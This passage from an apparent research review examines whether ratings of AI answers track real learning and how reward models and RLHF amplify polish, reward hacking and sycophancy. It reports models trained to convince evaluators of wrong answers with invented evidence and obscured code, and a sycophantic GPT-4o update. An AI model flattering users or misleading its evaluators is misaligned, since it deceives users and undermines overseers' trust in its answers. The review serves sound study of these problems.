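Morabito and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with changes in people's opinions of the model. They measured opinions with one questionnaire about its usefulness and ease of use and another about its intelligence. Opinions rose when the model met or exceeded expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 on the first questionnaire and 0.50 on the second) and when people became more confident in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the finished work made no detectable difference (−0.01 and 0.11).

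Part of this contrast may come from the measurements. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human judges, who agreed with one another no better. Such noisy scores would hide a modest relationship. But a person's opinion of a model and their report that it met expectations are similar judgements by the same person, so they are likely to be somewhat related. Reputation should also matter less in a preference comparison that hides the models' names, unless raters recognise a model by its style.

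### Summaries that people rated alike but understood differently

Planorama and the programming study measured how people did on a task. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to how well a text informs its readers. They recruited 150 people without medical training to read plain-language summaries of medical research. Each of 50 scientific abstracts had one summary written by a person and six written by AI under different instructions, such as to be simple or informative. Readers rated the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions that were the same for every version.

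The ratings were similar for human and AI summaries. The only significant difference from the human summaries was that one AI version scored lower for background information. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly with the human summaries, although differences in what they recalled in writing were not significant. Standard readability formulas didn't predict the difference in correct answers either, since they scored the AI summaries as easier to read.

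Individual ratings were still somewhat informative. When a reader rated a summary one standard deviation higher, their normalised score on the questions was about 0.04 higher. This was true of all five qualities they rated, and most strongly of how faithful the summary seemed to the original research. Guo and colleagues allowed for differences between readers and between abstracts, so the result doesn't simply mean that better readers gave higher ratings.

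Readers may therefore have had some sense of when they understood a summary, but not enough for the average ratings to reflect the difference between the human and AI versions. Attention could also explain the result, since someone who concentrated on a summary might have both liked it more and answered more questions correctly, even if its wording was no better. Having each reader judge two summaries of the same research would not fully separate these explanations, because the reader could learn from the first summary before being tested on the second. A study could avoid this problem by testing each reader on one randomly assigned summary and having other people compare the pair.

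## Ratings and test scores after AI explanations and tutoring

The experiments described so far used fixed plans and summaries. Someone studying with a chatbot can instead ask follow-up questions, request a hint or have it do the work, so the same model may teach one person a lot and another nothing. Many experiments have tested whether this kind of help improves learning, but far fewer have also asked participants how much they thought they had learned, which is necessary to tell whether their ratings would reflect differences in learning.

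### Whether AI help teaches

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports two experiments with fractions in addition to the reading test described earlier, with 1,222 participants in total. In the fractions experiments, some participants practised for about ten minutes with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had the solution to each problem and would give it on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the problems, while those who had practised alone solved 73%.

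Part of that gap may come from how the researchers filtered participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak students in the AI group could pass this filter by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone's skill beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the others. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying rather than learned less. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others.

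In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the 211-participant trial that Fan summarises, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI helped. Undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI, and about 70% of that group did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later, it was still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 SD, p = 0.068) and also wrote better essays without AI.

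The immediate result may be somewhat too high, because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during that test. Excluding rule-breakers reduced the effect to 0.15–0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identified them. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

The two studies may disagree because their participants used the AI differently. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Contractor and Reyes classified only 9% of their AI users as mainly having the AI do the work, 61% as using it as a tutor, and 27% as doing both. But participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, so better learners may have been more likely to ask for help than for answers.

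*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) provides stronger evidence that the type of use matters. It reports two experiments that taught basic Python programming to 176 students, about half of whom had access to ChatGPT. In the first experiment, the computer laboratory's software unexpectedly blocked copying and pasting. The researchers allowed it in the second, where students with ChatGPT made about three more requests for ready-made solutions and completed 1.7 more practice exercises than the ChatGPT users in the first. But among students who had completed the same number of exercises, those who could copy and paste solved 1.4 fewer of the 20 questions on the final test.

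These effects roughly cancelled out, and access to ChatGPT did not significantly change final scores in either experiment. Students who started with less knowledge did worse with ChatGPT than without it, once the researchers accounted for how many exercises each student had completed.

Contractor and Reyes nevertheless combined 14 other experiments and found that AI help improved learning by an average of 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). The experiments tested both ordinary chatbots and tutors with special restrictions, and compared them with different alternatives, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one product.

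### Whether learners notice the difference

Contractor and Reyes also asked students to rate their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10 before the first test. Among students without AI, the average rating rose from 1.56 to 4.79 during the session. Students with AI access rated themselves 0.10 points lower than that but then scored higher on the test. A week later, they rated themselves 0.22 points higher than students without AI, a difference that could be chance. Someone relying on these self-ratings would have missed the benefit of AI access.

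More specific questions got more accurate answers. Of the students who used AI, 88% said it had helped them. At the end of the study, the researchers asked all students how much AI access had changed their test score, or would have changed it. On average, students who had been allowed to use AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while the others overestimated it. This does not show that individual ratings would be accurate, because a group's average guess can be right even if its members cannot tell whether AI helped them personally.

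Lehmann and colleagues found the opposite error. After the final test, their students rated on a five-point scale how much they had learned. Among students whose test scores had improved by the same amount, those with ChatGPT gave ratings 0.34 points higher than those without it (p = 0.044). Ratings were 0.154 points higher for each additional question a student could solve after the lesson. Access to ChatGPT therefore raised perceived learning about as much as solving two more questions would have.

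The students overestimated their learning even though they had just taken the test and the software had confirmed each correct answer. But this analysis was exploratory, and its result was barely statistically significant. Test scores also measure learning imperfectly. The ChatGPT users improved slightly more on average, so some of their higher ratings may reflect learning that the test missed.

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, found that people's impressions of how much they have learned can match how well they do afterward. Participants learned about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from an AI summary or from web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who read the summary felt they had learned less and wrote shorter, less original advice, which other readers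 were less likely to follow. However, writing advice also depends on effort, so it measures learning less directly than a scored test does.

How people receive an explanation may affect their confidence even when the wording is the same. *Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment with 102 university students who predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. One group asked a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned texts the researchers had checked in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received no texts. All the students then wrote explanations and rated them.

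The gap between students' first prediction and their later self-rating, a measure of the illusion of explanatory depth, was largest in the chatbot group. This group also wrote less accurate explanations than students who received the texts directly. The groups averaged only 34 students. The chatbot may have widened the gap by raising students' confidence at the start, or students may have lowered their ratings afterwards because they recognized that they had explained the answers badly.

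People's judgments of their own learning were too low in one study, too high in another and roughly right in a third. This may be partly because each participant experienced only one condition. A student who studied with AI cannot know how much they would have learned without it, and may rate their knowledge against what they expected to learn from such a capable tool. Raters who compare two answers side by side at least have a common standard, but participants in these studies made no such comparison.

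### Four kinds of feedback on the same mistakes

An experiment on feedback comes closer to a rater's task, because every participant got help and only the form of the help differed. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) recruited 400 adults who could not yet turn a description of a fence into an equation. For example, suppose a farm has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular field, with one gate 12 feet wide and another 8 feet wide. The gates need no fencing, so the correct equation is $2x + 2y - 20 = 500$.

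Participants practised on three problems. After each attempt, the first group saw only the correct answer. The second also read a standard explanation with a diagram. The third got the same explanation, and after a mistake an AI added two or three sentences on what that person had done wrong. The fourth had a *Socratic tutor*, an AI that withheld the answer and asked questions to help the participant find it. One participant treated a whole side of a yard as missing because that side had a gate. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how much of the side the gate took up, and the participant corrected the equation.

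After practising, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that the feedback was helpful and that the instruction had prepared them well. Immediately afterwards, they took a test that included three harder versions of the practice problems.

| Feedback | Helpful (1–6) | Prepared me well (1–6) | Test score on practised skills | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 4.18 | 3.80 | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
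| Standard explanation | 4.43 | 3.85 | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
| Standard and personal explanation | 4.77 | 4.14 | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
| Socratic tutor | 5.03 | 4.67 | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

The three groups that received explanations, including the Socratic group, together rated their feedback 0.45 SD more helpful than the group that saw only the answers. Their test scores were 0.19 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.094). The Socratic tutor accounts for part of both differences. Without that group, they shrink to about 0.33 SD in helpfulness and 0.11 SD in test scores, based on the averages in the table.

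People clearly liked having an explanation, but the experiment cannot show that explanations taught them nothing. The 0.11 SD gain is about four percentage points, and given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 13.

The wording of the rating mattered here too. Excluding the Socratic group, people who read explanations felt only about 0.15 SD better prepared than those who saw just the answers, less than half the difference in their helpfulness ratings. As in the lecture experiments, the more specific question about preparedness may have made people think about the coming test.

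The comparison between the standard and personal explanations is the closest to a preference comparison between two written answers. People who received the personal version rated it 0.34 points more helpful but scored six percentage points lower. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.052 and p = 0.261), so this is only weak evidence that tailoring an explanation can please readers without teaching them more. Asher and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences may have been redundant or given people too much to take in.

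#### When the better teacher also got better ratings

The group taught by the Socratic tutor learned more and also gave higher ratings. It scored 0.24 SD higher on the practised skills than the two groups that only read explanations (p = 0.048), rated the feedback 0.34 SD more helpful and felt 0.52 SD better prepared. The researchers had predicted that the tutor would take longer, fail to improve learning and feel more draining. It took nearly twice as long, but participants found the session less demanding and less frustrating.

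The Harvard physics students, by contrast, disliked a method that made them struggle. One likely reason for the difference is that the Socratic tutor stayed with each problem until the participant solved it or had received six replies, and effort may feel productive when it soon ends in success. The tutor led people to the correct answer after 64% of their mistakes, and those who corrected more of their mistakes were less frustrated and scored higher.

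The experiment's results have other possible explanations. The researchers told the tutor to be encouraging, and its praise may have raised the ratings. The extra practice time may have raised the scores. The advantage also did not extend to a question that combined several skills, and the experiment included no later test to measure how long it lasted.

Participants rated the Socratic tutor after a whole session in which they had corrected their own errors. A rater in an ordinary preference comparison might see only the tutor's first reply, a short question that explains nothing, beside a full explanation, and might well choose the explanation. Rating complete sessions could therefore be fairer to interactive teaching than rating single replies, although Asher and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

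#### Signs of learning other than ratings

Across all four groups, test scores on the practised skills correlated at 0.26 with ratings of helpfulness, 0.31 with feeling prepared and −0.35 with frustration. They correlated much more strongly, at 0.58, with the number of practice problems people solved on their first attempt. These correlations partly reflect who was good at mathematics to begin with. Still, a developer trying to predict who had learned would have done better to use people's practice answers than their ratings of the feedback.

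Practice may also have helped participants predict their own scores. Before the test, they predicted an average score of 47%, and they scored about 48%. Readers of a single explanation have no practice answers to base a prediction on.

### Expert judgments of AI tutors

Experienced teachers might recognise good instruction better than learners do. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) collected expert ratings of AI tutors and measured how much students learned from them. Handshake AI funded the study, which recruited 2,383 people through the Handshake platform. Each student took a 27-question practice test for the mathematics or verbal part of the GRE, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. They took a second test immediately afterwards.

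Students gained 14.9 percentage points with human tutors and 7.8 with the videos. Those with AI tutors gained 6.15 points more than the video group (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two extra correct answers. Students with human tutors gained an average of 0.58 points more than those with AI tutors. The 90% interval for this difference, from 2.18 points in favour of the humans to 1.03 in favour of the AI, fell within the limits the researchers had set for calling the two equivalent.

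The evidence for equivalence is less solid than the number of students suggests. Only 140 sessions had a human tutor, and the verbal results alone did not establish equivalence. Without adjustment for starting scores, neither part of the test established it. The study also had no group that practised GRE questions without a tutor, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the tutor's explanations.

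For the ratings, 51 experts who had written GRE questions or taught the test for at least five years compared lesson plans and practice problems from different models, without knowing which model had produced which plan. In 2,028 reviews, they judged each pair on eight criteria, such as whether the plan addressed the student's mistakes and whether the answers were correct. Northcutt and colleagues turned these preferences into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, as developers do when they train a reward model.

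The experts had clear preferences. For most pairs of models, the confidence intervals of the scores did not overlap, and Anthropic's models, particularly the Opus versions, did well. Students also tended to dispute fewer answers from the models whose practice problems the experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.77). A disputed answer is not necessarily wrong, but this agreement suggests that the experts were not choosing arbitrarily.

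Northcutt and colleagues also used software to search the transcripts for six features that earlier research associates with good tutoring, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. The table shows the average percentage of these features found in each tutor's sessions, beside students' gains. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before replying.

| Tutor | Gain in test score (points) | 95% interval | Teaching features present |
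|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (extra-high) | 16.0 | 13.7–18.4 | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4–17.9 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4 | 13.1–17.8 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 11.8–16.7 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 | 12.0–16.2 | 68% |
| Opus 4.8 (off) | 13.6 | 11.3–16.0 | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 11.1–15.9 | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7–15.5 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9–15.0 | 73% |
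| Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8–15.4 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2 | 9.8–14.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 9.7–14.5 | 66% |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4–17.3 | 61% |

The Opus versions, which the experts liked, ranked first, sixth and tenth among the 12 AI tutors for learning gains. Opus 5 showed the most teaching features but had the third-lowest gain. Across the AI tutors, the rank correlation between teaching features and gains was near zero (−0.01). Human tutors showed the fewest features, although the software may miss them more often in speech than in typed chat. Northcutt and colleagues also note that some models that scored poorly for teaching produced gains comparable to human tutors'.

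#### Whether the gains can rank the tutors

The intervals around these figures are too wide to show that the experts could not recognise good teaching. The best and worst AI tutors differ by 3.9 points, about one question out of 27, and the differences among all 12 were not statistically significant (p = 0.755).

The spread of the gains shows how little they can reveal about the experts. The 12 averages have a standard deviation of about 1.33 points. Judging by the intervals, each average has a standard error of about 1.20 points, so 12 equally good tutors would differ by nearly as much through chance. Removing that chance variation leaves a rough estimate of the real differences:

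$$\sqrt{1.33^2 - 1.20^2} \approx 0.57 \text{ points}$$

If the real differences are that small, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the measured gains at only about 0.43 (0.57/1.33). With a dozen tutors, a correlation that small can't be distinguished from zero, so the study can't show whether the experts were excellent judges of learning or were guessing. Reliably detecting a two-point difference between two tutors would take roughly 900 sessions with each, but most of these tutors had about 160.

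Experts saw large differences in quality between the lesson plans, but students' scores changed by similar amounts whichever model they used for an hour. This limits how much the experts' preferences can have mattered. A good plan may make little difference if students can ask about whatever confuses them. The experts also judged the materials without seeing the conversations in which students used them.

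The experts could not see how fast the tutor replied. In mathematics sessions, students whose tutors replied faster sent more messages, and students who sent more messages solved more practice problems. Each ten additional problems solved was associated with a 5.6-point larger gain. Northcutt and colleagues found this pattern after trying many combinations of measures, and it was not significant in the verbal sessions. More able students may also solve more problems and improve faster whichever tutor they have.

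The students' own opinions might be a better test of ratings than the experts' opinions. After each of the 2,139 AI sessions, students rated how helpful the conversation had been from 1 to 5, then took the second test. Northcutt and colleagues report each model's average rating but not whether students who gave higher ratings learned more. With that many sessions, a study could detect a correlation as small as 0.06, and the researchers have released their data. An analysis would need to account for starting scores and for the possibility that confident students both rate their tutor highly and do well on the test.

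## What happens when a model is trained on these ratings

A rater who slightly overvalues polish does little harm in one comparison, but training applies the same preference to thousands of answers and moves the chatbot towards whatever scores highest. Those answers score well partly on merit and partly on features that please raters without helping readers, and training strengthens both.

### Picking the best-rated of 16 answers

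A simple model shows how much of each the chatbot gains. Suppose it writes many answers to one question, and each receives the rating

$$R = I + bS + \varepsilon$$

Here $I$ is how much the answer informs, and $S$ measures the qualities that make it seem informative without informing anyone, such as an impressive layout. The number $b$ is the weight raters give to $S$ compared with $I$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. $I$, $S$ and $\varepsilon$ all follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

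If $b$ is 2 and $I$ and $S$ are unrelated, a rater comparing two of these answers will prefer the more informative one 63% of the time. Readers in the comprehension experiments put pairs of texts in the right order about as often, so the model's raters are not unusually bad judges.

Now the developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 SD above the average, and each quality rises by 1.77 times its correlation with the rating. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $I$ and $S$, the changes are

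$$\Delta I = 1.77 \times \frac{1+b\rho}{\sqrt{2+b^2+2b\rho}} \qquad\qquad \Delta S = 1.77 \times \frac{b+\rho}{\sqrt{2+b^2+2b\rho}}$$

| Correlation of $I$ and $S$ | Rater prefers the more informative of two answers | Change in $S$ | Change in $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 75% | +1.56 SD | +1.25 SD |
| 0 | 63% | +1.44 SD | +0.72 SD |
| −0.5 | 50% | +1.32 SD | 0 |
| −0.6 | 47% | +1.30 SD | −0.19 SD |

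When $I$ and $S$ are unrelated, the chosen answer is on average 0.72 SD higher in $I$ than a typical answer, but the gain in $S$ is twice as large. A developer who could observe $I$ directly would gain 1.77 SD. At a correlation of −0.5, selection raises $S$ and leaves $I$ unchanged on average. At −0.6, it makes answers less informative, even though a rater comparing two answers would pick the less informative one only 53% of the time.

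In general, informing falls when $1 + b\rho$ is negative, that is, when the correlation $\rho$ is below $-1/b$. This cannot happen if raters give $S$ no more weight than $I$, because no correlation is below −1. The more weight they give $S$ relative to $I$, the weaker the negative correlation needed to make informing fall.

Selecting more strongly makes the error larger. With a correlation of −0.6, keeping the top-rated of 1,000 answers lowers how much the chosen answer informs by 0.34 SD, compared with 0.19 SD for the top-rated of 16. Collecting more ratings does not help either. If the developer averages away all the noise, the drop for the top-rated of 16 grows to 0.22 SD, because the choice then follows the raters' shared mistake more closely.

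#### From selection to training

Developers sometimes pick the best of several answers in this way, a technique called *best-of-n sampling*. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a similar rule applies to both methods. A trait becomes more common if it already appears more often in the model's highest-scoring answers than in its answers overall.

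Researchers tested whether reward models favor *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. For each question where the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

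Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give another reason to take the simple model seriously. They trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. The gains closely resembled those from choosing among independent draws from a bell curve with noisy feedback. They grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data brings a reward model closer to its raters only very slowly.

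#### When seeming informative competes with informing

A negative correlation is plausible when polish replaces work that the reader should do. Of the two answers about the medical test, only A does this. If a chatbot's answers to a question differ mainly in how much they leave to the reader, the ones that seem most informative may teach the least. The Harvard physics classes showed the same pattern. A strict word limit could also create a trade-off, since technical terms and summaries leave fewer words for the reasoning.

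In other cases the correlation should be positive, for instance when answers differ mainly in how clearly they order their steps. The formula requires the correlation among a chatbot's own answers to one question, which nobody has measured. The value of −0.6 is only an illustration, and the real correlation may be very different.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways it can happen. In the *regressional* kind, a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting the cases that score highest partly selects those the measure overrates. The selection model with unrelated qualities is an example. In the *extremal* kind, optimisation reaches cases unlike any in which the correlation held.

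Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when the goal and the error in the measure depend on each other. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, pushing the measure up always raises the goal too. This result does not cover raters with a $b$ of 2, because their error varies more than informing does. In another of the paper's examples, where extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve and occur mostly when the goal is low, pushing the measure up drives the goal towards its minimum.

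With bell curves, informing either rises throughout or falls throughout. Experiments more often find a rise followed by a fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained a chatbot against one reward model and tracked its score on a "gold" reward model that stood in for human raters. The gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the drift from the original chatbot, the same $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ that appears in the training formula. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score climbs at first, but beyond a certain drift the second term outweighs the first. Penalizing drift, the usual precaution, did not measurably improve the gold score that the chatbot reached for a given amount of drift.

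Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the same pattern with a recent model. They trained it for 200 steps to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences, and separately to write stories. The reward models' scores kept rising, but by the end of training the scores on outside benchmarks had fallen from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 for stories.

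The trained models had also become repetitive. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Starting a single reply with "Okay" is harmless, so a psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to object. Raters who judge one pair at a time don't see the repetition across many replies.

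How much readers learn from the answers could also rise and then fall, for a similar reason. Early in training, answers differ in obvious faults, such as errors or irrelevant passages, and removing these makes the answers seem better and helps readers learn more. Once most of these faults are gone, answers may differ mainly in how much work they leave to the reader, and the correlation between how good an answer seems and how much readers learn from it could turn negative. This is a conjecture, since these experiments tracked benchmark scores or another reward model's scores and did not test any readers.

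### Reward models and AI judges that exaggerate

The selection model assumes that the score matches what raters think, but a reward model can give some features more weight than raters do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness.

To make each pair, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, so the side effects of rewriting should not favour either one. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

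People preferred the padded version of an answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For versions with jargon, the figures were 20.9% for people and 47.5% for the reward models. The reward models also gave the higher score to vague answers, which touched on many points without explaining any, in about 61% of pairs, much more often than people preferred them.

The reward models did not exaggerate people's preferences for every feature. They chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, while the AI judges chose it in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

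The reward models' preference for jargon may come from their training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Technical terms probably often appear in answers that are better for other reasons, but a reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it can learn to reward the terms themselves. When jargon was the main difference between two answers, people mostly rejected the one that had it.

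In the selection model, this kind of exaggeration raises $b$, the weight on $S$. Suppose that weight is 2 for the raters and 3 for the reward model. At a correlation of −0.5, picking the best of 16 answers by the raters' judgments doesn't change how much the chosen answer informs on average, but picking by the reward model's scores lowers it by 0.31 SD.

The study used short English exchanges, and the researchers judged the vague answers themselves. Still, the gaps for length and jargon are too large to be chance. The researchers reduced them by training the reward models further on pairs in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled version was marked as the worse answer. This lowered the preference for length to 45.2% and for jargon to just over 23%. The extra training brings reward models closer to raters, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the raters share.

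Human data may also be less biased than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In the dataset with the strongest preference for agreement, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the dataset with the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

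The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When the mistaken claim was about a moral or personal matter, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators recruited in five countries to represent diverse values favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. So what a model learns from ratings depends on who gives them and what the project asks them to judge.

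### Models that learned to convince their evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct early test of how a model's training affects the people who judge its answers, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with RLHF on two tasks, then paid people to decide whether the answers were correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

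The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and another trained on judgments of similar arguments.

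| Task | Change in answers approved | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' real accuracy, but it made them better at defending wrong answers, with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. One model made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs the models wrote also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. These evaluators, who were programmers, spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness does not explain the evaluators'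 mistakes.

#### What a later check found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the reading task. The training software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. Under these conditions, the chatbot could not learn to answer correctly.

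They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer chatbot and had it reason before answering. This time RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the chatbot learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen and colleagues' result was therefore fragile. The check covered only one of their three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, although shortened problems also affected roughly a third of the programming task.

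The original experiment is thus weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when the judge cannot observe the quality that matters. Developers can help a reward model judge correctness by giving it the passage, but they have no equivalent document that shows whether an explanation informs the reader. A reward model for explanations is in that respect closer to the flawed set-up than to the repaired one.

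Evidence from finished chatbots is thinner. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

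OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. It says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour more agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

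Short-term feedback also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company's other tests also looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. A trial based on users' immediate reactions was unlikely to reveal a fault that training on such reactions had encouraged.

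The episode shows that the problem can reach a widely used product, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the clicks. OpenAI altered several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and has not published a test of each one alone. No one measured whether users learned less, either. Experiments on hindsight feedback come closer to measuring that, and they found that training on immediate ratings lowered users' actual benefit.

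### Why ratings still help, and what else guides training

Ratings are good at correcting obvious failures, such as an answer that ignores the question, so they can improve a chatbot with many such faults even when they are a poor measure of how well its answers inform. Studies that found problems with ratings also found benefits. In the repaired reading task, a reward model built from ordinary preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored corrections above agreement on most questions, and that selecting answers by those scores made the model more truthful on those questions.

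Ratings also have less influence than they once did. According to Baldo and colleagues, developers now routinely base rewards on automatic checks where possible, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on computer code. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly have an AI judge score answers against a written list of criteria (a *rubric*). OpenAI also starts with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, and uses clicks and other signals to help teach models to apply it.

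Adding a second reward that tracks informing can make a large difference even if the raters' mistake remains, as long as the reward outweighs it. Suppose the total score becomes $3I + 2S + \varepsilon$. At a correlation of −0.6, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers then raises informing by 1.22 SD, whereas picking by the rating alone lowers it by 0.19 SD.

But most of the available signals don't measure whether an answer informs the reader. A program that checks the final figure in the medical test example would give A and B the same score, because both arrive at 2%, so the human rating would still decide between them.

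Rubrics can cover more than correctness, but they reward only what their writers thought to include, and their wording can introduce new errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than a version trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, wrongful agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

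Developers can also add penalties as problems appear. Baldo and colleagues had a second AI model read the chatbot's answers during training, look for habits the reward model seemed to favour, and write a penalty for each. With these penalties, the counselling model finished at 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the story writer at 60.5 instead of 54.8. The method works on habits visible in the text, such as starting every reply with "Okay". An explanation that readers enjoy and soon forget may contain no such habit. A developer could write a rule that favours leaving the last step to the reader, as B does, but would first need evidence from tests with actual readers that the step helps.

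## How to build a delayed comprehension test

To find out whether answer A or B about the medical test informs people better, a researcher can give each one to a different group of readers and test both groups a few days later. The hard parts are writing questions that are fair to both answers and getting enough readers to come back for the test.

### From pretest to scoring

Before the experiment, someone who has not read A or B should write the test questions and a scoring key, using the user's question and reliable sources on the subject. A writer who had read A might ask for the definition of sensitivity, which B never gives. The key should come from the sources because a key taken from an answer would give readers credit for learning that answer's mistakes.

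Readers first take a pretest to measure what they already know. For the medical test, it could include questions on percentages and one on interpreting a test result. These questions should differ from the final ones, or readers will search the answer they read for the solutions. A computer then assigns each reader to A or B at random, so the two groups are similar on average, even in ways nobody measured.

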